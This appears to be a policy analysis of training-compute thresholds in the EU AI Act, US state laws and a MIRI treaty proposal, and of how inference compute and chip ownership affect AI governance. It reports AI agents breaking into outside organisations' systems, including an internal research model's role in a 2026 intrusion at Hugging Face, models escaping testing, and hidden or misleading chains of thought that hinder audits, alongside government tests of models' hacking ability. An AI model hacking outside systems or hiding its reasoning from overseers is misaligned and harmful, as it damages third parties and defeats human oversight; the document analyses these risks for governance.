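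The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to practical problems, such as missing technical standards, that had delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. There is no public sign of a delegated act on the threshold, so it still appears to be 10²⁵. France and Germany's proposal to raise it would still leave inference compute uncounted, and would exempt more models that are trained with relatively little compute but can be improved by inference.

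### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American threshold. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

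The order also required reports on large computing clusters, defined by a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. This requirement covered a company's machines, which can run models as well as train them, so the reports would have given the government some information about inference capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

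California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, keeps the same threshold. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. SB 53 thus makes explicit what must be inferred from a general rule in the EU guidelines, but it has no comparable rule on synthetic data or on a teacher model's training.

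The two thresholds cover quite different groups of models. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 exceed the EU's threshold but not California's, while Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 exceed both.

SB 53 adds a test of company size that the EU lacks. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up that used investors' money to train a model with 10²⁶ operations would not need such a framework until its annual revenue passed $500 million. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update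 these definitions, though the legislature would have to make any change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, so nobody would have had to add the two training runs together. Later negotiations brought the act closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

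Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could in principle find risks that depend on heavy inference, but only at companies that the law already treats as large frontier developers.

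### A treaty that would ban training

MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes a treaty that would stop developers from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they can do so safely. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the treaty has three thresholds. Developers would have to declare training runs above 10²² FLOP, get approval for them and accept oversight. Post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP and training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

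These thresholds are very low by current standards. The Commission's guidelines list eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, all of which took more than 10²² FLOP to train and would have needed approval under the treaty. gpt-oss-120b used nearly five times the upper limit, so the treaty would have prohibited its training, yet it is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Ord's rough estimate for Grok 4's post-training, 10²⁶ FLOP, is a thousand times the proposed limit for that stage.

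A separate limit on post-training is useful because strong base models already exist, and someone could train one to reason at length without starting a new pre-training run. Under an overall limit that counted only new runs, that person could use ten times as much compute. The treaty would therefore restrict one way of making a model better at using inference, although its compute thresholds don't limit how long anyone runs the resulting model.

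### Models that stay inside the company

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Placing a model on the market usually means offering it through an app, a download or a paid API. But the European Commission also includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that ran an unreleased model behind its customer service would probably be covered. If the model only helps researchers build its successor, the company can argue that this is research and development, while a regulator can respond that the company's products depend on it.

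In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for the research organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) finds four readings of the Act that would bring internal deployment within its scope, and weighs them against objections, including an exception for scientific research and development. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt.

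The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It also notes doubt over whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

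Some EU duties can cover the period before a model's release. A developer that plans to market a model may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. Once the model is on the market, the duty to manage systemic risk covers its whole lifecycle, which the Commission says begins at the start of the main pre-training run. The duties to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content, by contrast, apply to models placed on the market. A developer that never markets a model in any of the senses above could avoid all of these duties, however much compute it used.

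California's law covers more of what a company does before release. A firm becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. In its published framework, a large frontier developer must address catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Only the transparency report isn't required until release. MIRI's proposal would apply whether or not a model is released, because it would prohibit the training itself.

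The table shows which kinds of compute count towards each threshold. California's column is also the closest guide to the similar laws in New York and Illinois. For MIRI's proposal, the table follows Ruiloba Portilla's summary, which does not discuss synthetic data or teacher models.

| Kind of compute | EU AI Act (10²⁵) | California SB 53 (10²⁶) | 2023 US order, revoked (10²⁶) | MIRI proposal (10²² to 10²⁴) |
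|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule | Yes, by name | Not specified | Yes, with its own limit of 10²³ |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Training a teacher model | No | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Inference at deployment | No | No | No | No |

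## Do training-compute thresholds still pick out the dangerous models?

A compute threshold works like a screening test, using one easy measurement to decide which models need a closer look. It can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one, and missing a dangerous one is usually worse. A provider whose harmless model crosses the EU's threshold has to notify the Commission and can contest the presumption of systemic risk, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold may get no outside scrutiny.

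The error rates of compute thresholds are unknown because nobody has a list of confirmed dangerous models to check them against. Individual models can still turn out to be on the wrong side of a threshold. One standard for judging this comes from the AI Act, which presumes that models above its threshold match or exceed the most advanced ones. Another is how well models carry out cyberattacks in government tests.

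### Models below the thresholds

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known example of a highly capable model that falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* (ICML 2026) puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and notes that it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. That figure might cover only pre-training. If DeepSeek used another fifth for reinforcement learning, as it did for R1-Zero, the total would be 4.2 × 10²⁴, still less than half the threshold. Epoch AI has no estimate for o1 but thinks it exceeds 10²⁵, because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. R1 and o1 are therefore probably on opposite sides of the threshold, even though they performed similarly.

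By the AI Act's standard, the threshold should have covered R1, which matched one of the most advanced models of its time. It is less clear that R1 was dangerous. The scores developers report come mostly from tests of mathematics, science and programming, which are poor evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a network or make a weapon.

The threshold also puts two models from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in the wrong order. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company's technical report, GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained its base model on 28.5 trillion tokens:

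6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

GLM-5 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if post-training took nearly half as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's older GLM-4 took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. Yet Z.ai reports that GLM-5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are roughly two years newer than GLM-4.

Its successor GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is a better case for studying danger because two governments have tested its hacking ability. It too has 40 billion active parameters, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists its training data as undisclosed. By the same formula, it would have needed about 42 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 417 trillion to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. Z.ai could plausibly have used 42 trillion, but 417 trillion would be almost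 15 times as many as GLM-5 used. GLM-5.2 could therefore be above or below the EU's threshold, but it is almost certainly below California's. The same is true of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and would cross the two thresholds at 34 trillion and 340 trillion tokens.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both find GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is only four months older. On AISI's simulated corporate network, however, GLM-5.2 did less well, getting about as far as Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6's training compute is unknown, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Opus 4.6 took at least as much, it is above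 California's threshold, while GLM-5.2 is below it despite having similar cyber abilities.

The strongest closed models are still well ahead. These are CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (difficult security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

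The developers haven't disclosed the training compute of the three closed models, but all three probably used well over 10²⁵ FLOP. If so, the EU's threshold catches the leaders but may miss models that match them a few months later. AISI puts that lag at 4 to 7 months for the open-weight models it tested in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. According to a Z.ai post quoted by SemiAnalysis, all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2.

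A model in second place can be more dangerous than its scores suggest if anyone can download it. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. Users hardly need to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, since the model never refused any of the ten attack-building tasks CAISI used to test them.

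The evidence on biology is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than US models did. It graded whether the model complied and in how much detail, without checking accuracy, so the result shows GLM-5.2's willingness to help but not its ability. Epoch AI searched for specialised biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, and found none. The threshold therefore hasn't flagged any specialised biology models, though some may be capable.

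Much smaller models are enough for ordinary crime. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Training even a 30-billion-parameter model on as many tokens as GLM-5 would take only 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Puri broke down real disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns into the text, images and audio they required, then measured the compute a model would need to produce them. Ten Nvidia V100 chips would be enough for every campaign, and together they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

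Puri assumes that small models write and speak convincingly enough for this work, and concedes that nobody has fully proved it. The campaigns are also less severe than the catastrophes that the highest thresholds are meant for, so missing some of them may not be a failure of those thresholds.

### Models above the thresholds

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. It grades only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The number of models above the threshold has surely grown since then, because the newest ones on the list are from Claude Opus 4's generation.

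Many of the 33 would be hard to call dangerous today. Three (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) generate video. The list also includes GPT-4, which has been public since March 2023 and took twice the EU's threshold to train, and little-known models such as Aramco's Metabrain, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises as the best models improve, so an older model can stop meeting it while still exceeding the compute threshold.

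Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds will grow. They projected that the world's AI compute would increase about fourfold a year and assumed that 40 percent of it would train publicly released models (30 percent from 2027). They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to a few very large runs. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90 percent of it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar approach but counted only notable models, such as those with state-of-the-art performance or many users.

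| Forecast | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's bracketed range is a 90 percent confidence interval, while Epoch AI's runs from the result of a cautious scenario to that of an aggressive one. Both forecasts count all the models that will exist, and the number that the law covers will differ. For instance, some developers will never offer their models in the EU, and some companies that modify a model will take on legal duties of their own.

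Epoch AI's first forecast date is only weeks away, but outsiders can't properly check its forecast of 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, because developers of closed models have disclosed too little since mid-2025. In Epoch AI's public estimates, only Grok-3 and Grok 4 clearly exceed that level, though Claude Opus 4 may too.

Both forecasts extrapolate from a period when developers gained capability mainly by making training runs larger. If developers put more of their compute into inference than the forecasts assume, fewer models will cross a fixed threshold. Regulators will then have fewer false alarms, but they may also miss more of the dangerous ones. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would be less sensitive to overall growth in training compute. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with little change through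 2028.

### Token budgets and cyberattacks

AISI compared the open and closed models on its narrow cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. An attacker can use more. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the best recent models' time horizon on these tasks about sevenfold. AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months at the lower limit. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so using 20 times the tokens lengthens the horizon about as much as 13 months of progress in the models themselves. The same calculation gives 12 months for one model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

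That is longer than the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker who gives GLM-5.2 50 million tokens could do better than someone using the best closed model available at the time with 2.5 million. A regulator who tested only at the smaller budget would then underestimate what a model below the threshold can do.

Extra tokens don't seem to help the open models overtake closed ones that get the same budget. When AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens on the 32-step corporate network. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as the eleventh, and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than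 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best closed model of its time. AISI can't tell whether the two models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

The gap can widen as inference budgets grow, because newer models gain more from each extra token. AISI finds that the best models from the past year improve about 60 percent faster when it measures them at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, also found that models released in November 2025 gained more from large budgets than earlier models did. Both findings suggest that the strongest models benefit most from extra inference compute, though neither separates the effect of a model's training compute from that of its age.

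An attacker would need little money. In the joint study, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and AISI warns that a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. A full 100-million-token run on the corporate network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, but AISI estimates that it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Real attacks would fail more often, because these networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but an attacker could afford many failures at these prices.

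Cryptography provides an example of capability gained through spending at deployment. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, and the scheme's designers withdrew it the next day. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model usage.

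None of that usage counts towards a compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations of training, $100,000 would pay for about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, a seventieth of the EU's threshold. A pre-release test that spent a few dollars per attempt could easily have missed an ability that appears only with this much inference.

But the attack on HAWK doesn't show that a model below a threshold can be dangerous, because Mythos Preview was one of the most capable models in existence and its training compute, though undisclosed, was probably very large. Anthropic's result leaves open whether a smaller model could have found the attack with $100,000 of usage, or with $10 million. GLM-5.2 failed to get past the eleventh step of AISI's network, which is a reason to doubt that it could, though breaking into a network and analysing a signature scheme are very different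 tasks. A useful experiment would give several models with known training compute the same cryptographic problem and the same large budget.

### Longer answers or more efficient training?

Fixed thresholds would go out of date even if no model reasoned at length, because developers keep getting more capability from each operation of training through better data, better model designs and distillation. A threshold that once marked the frontier then falls below it, while models trained with less compute reach the abilities that worried legislators when they set the threshold.

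Inference only partly explains how R1, a lightly trained model, matched the frontier, although Caparelli Piochi presents R1 as a case of inference making this possible. Both R1 and o1 reason at length before they answer, so that alone can't explain how R1 matched o1 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. More efficient training probably accounts for most of that difference. Inference matters more in a comparison with GPT-4o, which also took about ten times R1's training compute but doesn't write out long chains of reasoning. R1-Zero far outscored GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, but it could make use of long answers only because DeepSeek had trained it to.

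The other misses look similar. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 when both had the same token budget, so its developer must have closed the gap through training. Puri found the same trend in more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard, where the model size needed to average 35 percent on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Much of that drop is probably real because it is so large, though developers may have tuned some of the models to the tests.

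According to a footnote in the joint post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, regulators could keep up by adjusting the threshold from time to time if more efficient pre-training were the only change. But developers have also added new methods whose effects on capability nobody can yet predict from compute. Distillation is an old example of how large such effects can be. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher model's performance and took 3 percent as much compute to train.

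Adjusting the threshold is awkward because more efficient training is a reason to lower it, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Adjusting it also can't account for inference compute. The same downloaded weights may be harmless when someone uses them for a 1,000-token answer and dangerous when someone runs them as an agent for 100 million tokens, though the training compute is identical.

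### Is the proxy still worth using?

In July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She argued that fixed thresholds rely on predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that people can't do this. R1 and GLM-5 support her criticism of fixed thresholds. Defenders can reply that their case never depended on such precise predictions. Heim and Koessler had already called compute a crude proxy, useful for choosing which models to examine, and the most capable models still seem to use a lot of training compute.

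In a February 2025 essay, Ord warned that inference "threatens to break this entire approach" of regulating models by training compute. He suggested that deep research, an OpenAI product based on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically staying below that threshold. He did not think regulators could simply add inference to the count, because existing thresholds identify dangerous models, and a count that included inference would also have to depend on how each person used the model.

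By October 2025, Ord wrote only that inference "complicates" thresholds, and that this alone was no reason to abandon them. Heavily trained models benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that used a lot of training compute. AISI's later results support his view, because open models kept the same position relative to closed ones when all the models got more tokens.

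However, a ranking is enough only if the most capable models are the dangerous ones. That is a reasonable assumption for new risks, which will presumably appear first in those models, but not for breaking into a badly defended hospital's network. If a model as good as Opus 4.6 can do that, the hospital is in danger whether or not better models exist above the threshold. Ord's February warning still holds for this second kind of danger, although more efficient training has so far contributed more to it than inference has.

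The joint Epoch AI and Google DeepMind post favors keeping compute as one measure among several. Compute is known in advance, can be checked later, and allows comparisons between companies. But the post warns that compute may become less reliable even for identifying the frontier, as tools and other software contribute more. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model much better at programming without further training.

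*The Inference Gap* goes further and identifies three failures. Developers can train a model below the threshold and then run it with heavy inference, safety tests at a fixed inference budget miss abilities that need a larger one, and hidden or misleading chains of thought make models hard to audit. Caparelli Piochi concludes that deployment architecture has "superseded" governance based on training. The criticism of fixed test budgets has the best support, since AISI's measurements show this problem. It applies to models both above and below a threshold.

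The claim about agents is less convincing. The paper says that the combined inference from a single agentic task with hundreds of model calls can far exceed the model's training compute. For GLM-5, that would take more than 85 trillion tokens, or three times its training data, while the largest run AISI mentions used a billion tokens. The case against thresholds doesn't depend on that much inference, because a few dollars' worth can already make a large difference to an attack.

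Ruiloba Portilla offers the most direct defence of thresholds. Scores in his data levelled off as token budgets grew, so he infers that training compute limits how far inference can take a model, and that a threshold therefore still limits capability. But his data came mostly from exam-style tests. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on AISI's simulated networks rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute and did not plateau. Any ceiling on performance in such attacks may be too high to offer much protection.

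He is also defending a much lower threshold than the ones in force. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out both R1 and GLM-5. His argument therefore supports a threshold at that level better than it supports the EU's. But a lower threshold would also cover more models, most of them probably harmless. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, about ten times as many as it had found above 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover some number in between.

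## Is inference compute harder to concentrate in a few hands?

Governments cannot take back a model's weights once anyone can download them, but they might still limit who has enough chips to run the model at length. How well that works depends on how much inference someone wants. Many organisations can get the hardware to generate a few very long answers, but a handful of companies own most of the hardware that can generate millions of them.

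### What the hardware has to do

In a large training run, thousands of chips process different pieces of text at once. After each step they must combine their corrections to the weights before any can continue, so developers usually put the chips in one place and link them with fast connections. Separate requests to a finished model don't depend on each other, so they can be handled by data centres as far apart as Portugal and Japan. Using distant sites also spreads out the demand for electricity. In his Forethought essay, Ord noted that a government hoping to gain influence over AI companies by approving power plants faster would then have less to offer them.

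Inference still needs a minimum amount of hardware, mainly because of memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot with a trillion parameters, as an example. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the chips must hold all of them in fast memory even though each token uses only a small part of the model. An Nvidia GB200 chip has about 186 gigabytes, so Kimi K2.6 needs at least three of them, closely linked. The smaller gpt-oss-120b would fit on one. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, so it would need eight.

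Nvidia links GB200s in racks of 72. The table shows how long one rack would take to do three jobs, assuming it trains at 30 percent of its peak speed and runs Kimi K2.6 at the speed Epoch AI estimates for contexts of 128,000 tokens.

| Job | Time on one rack |
|---|---|
| Training with 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's threshold) | about 18 months |
| Training with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the estimate for Grok 4) | about 73 years |
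| Writing 100 million tokens | under 3 hours |

If anything, the training times are underestimates, because they assume the peak speed for 4-bit arithmetic and training usually needs more precision. Someone who rented a rack for an afternoon could match the 100 million tokens used in AISI's largest test on its simulated corporate network, but could complete only a tiny fraction of a frontier training run.

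Large operators pay less for each token. To generate the next token for its requests, a rack has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds whether it is handling 87 requests or 869. By Epoch AI's formula for fairly short requests, a rack with 87 requests generates about a seventh as many tokens as one with 869, so each token costs about seven times as much. A company with many customers can easily keep its racks full. A person running hundreds of separate attempts at the same problem can also fill a rack, but a person running one long chain of reasoning can't.

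Running a large number of agents at once takes many racks of chips. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens per second, and at that speed one rack could run about 300 agents with long contexts. The 950 agents in Anthropic's search of DNA databases would have needed just over three racks, if Claude were the size of Kimi K2.6. A million agents would need about 3,400 racks, or 7 percent of all the GB200 and newer GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Smaller models need far fewer racks for the same number of agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon run on cheap models.

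### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data leave out some owners, so the true share may be lower. But ownership seems to have become more concentrated while reasoning models became widely used.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and the cloud companies also rent to much smaller customers. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

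| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. The chips sold worldwide by then were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which Epoch AI thinks between 12 and 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used between 38 and 51 percent of the compute in operation.

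That share will probably grow. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the total, and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another.

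Nobody has a good figure for how much of the world's AI compute serves inference. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) estimates the share at about two-thirds, up from one-third in 2023, and reports that the cloud company CoreWeave uses more than half of its fleet for inference. Activant is an investment firm, so its estimate deserves some caution. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, but a higher global share is plausible because OpenAI does far more research than most users of AI chips.

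Ord expects inference to be harder to control because many more companies can supply it. He thinks this will weaken export controls on chips, the monitoring of large data centres, and "know-your-customer" rules, which require cloud companies to check who is renting from them. He also suggests that smaller companies may find it easier to compete, since a developer that pays more to serve each customer gains less from having many customers. However, the savings from full racks favour larger companies, and so far the largest have been gaining share.

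Customer checks at five companies would still cover most of the world's chips. But the other 29 percent is about 5.8 million H100 equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI was using, and a customer turned away by Amazon might need only a few dozen. Even if cloud companies could tell what their customers' chips were doing, the checks would be much better at stopping someone who wants to run a million agents than someone who wants to run ten.

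### A hundredth as many copies

Ord's example of a model that needs 100 times the usual inference shows why large fleets matter. Suppose a company owns 5,000 racks, and a thief who has stolen its model owns five. At 300 agents per rack, they could run these numbers of agents:

| | Company | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Ability comes from training | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| Same ability, with 100 times the inference per task | 15,000 | 15 |

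In both cases, the company has a thousand times as many agents as the thief. In the second, the company still has as many agents as a large firm has workers, but the thief has only 15. A thief with 1,500 skilled agents could attack hundreds of organisations at once. Fifteen agents could not do that, though they would be more than enough to attack one hospital.

Ord adds that the company could instead keep all 1.5 million agents and accept that each works 100 times more slowly. Amodei has estimated that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If they were 100 times slower, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and full human speed.

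The number of copies falls exactly a hundredfold if the extra compute goes into separate attempts. It can fall further if the compute goes into longer contexts, because each request then needs more memory and each token needs more computation. In Epoch AI's model, raising the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, a 16-fold increase, cuts the world's output by a factor of 40.

How much a thief gains from stealing a model's weights also depends on what the weights would have cost to produce. In his Forethought essay, Ord imagined training compute staying at about GPT-4's level while inference grew a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training GPT-4 would have cost about $15 million in 2024, and training a model of the same ability two years later would have cost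 less than $1 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. For a thief serving that many customers, the saving would be tiny compared with the cost of inference.

This makes the weights look less valuable than they are. A thief also benefits from the research behind the model, which usually costs far more than the final training run, and from the reinforcement learning that taught it to use long answers well. By October 2025, Ord claimed only that inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. That is more accurate, though it applies only to thieves who want to run a model at scale.

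Inference also makes the quality of the AI people can use depend more on how much they can pay. Ord recalls Andy Warhol's observation that the President and a man on the street corner drink the same Coca-Cola. AI subscriptions were like that for a while, but OpenAI then began charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. A company with its own fleet of chips can give its researchers far more inference than it sells to anyone.

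### How quickly prices fall

The cost of getting a given level of performance from AI falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across all the tests, the cost of a fixed score fell about 13-fold a year.

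Ruiloba Portilla's median for the same kind of decline was 73-fold a year, and timing may be the main reason for the difference. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several levels on Artificial Analysis's index. If models had reached most of those levels only recently, his trends would mainly reflect the steep early decline.

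The two studies also used different tests, and the choice of test strongly affects the measured decline. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year in games and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 benchmark but only 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME. Ruiloba Portilla's result also depends on the method, since one of his alternatives gave 27-fold. Thirteen-fold is the safer figure for planning more than a year ahead, because it covers both the early drop and the slower decline that follows.

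If prices fell 13-fold a year, a result that needs 100 times the usual spending today would cost the usual amount in about 22 months. If they fell 73-fold a year, it would take 13 months. The owner of a large fleet of chips therefore gets a head start of a year or two on any particular ability. That could be very valuable to a company using AI to build its next model, and it would give defenders some time to fix software before ordinary criminals could afford the same attacks.

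Customers' bills haven't fallen nearly this fast. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of the same model fell by about 10 percent a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about 52 percent a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because the number of tokens reasoning models used grew faster than the price per token fell.

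These results are compatible with a 13-fold decline. Roodman and Bye looked at the price of the cheapest model that has last year's ability, while Zhu's figures describe the whole market, where many customers switch to newer models that write longer answers. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated rate by two-thirds, though it barely changed the ranking of the models.

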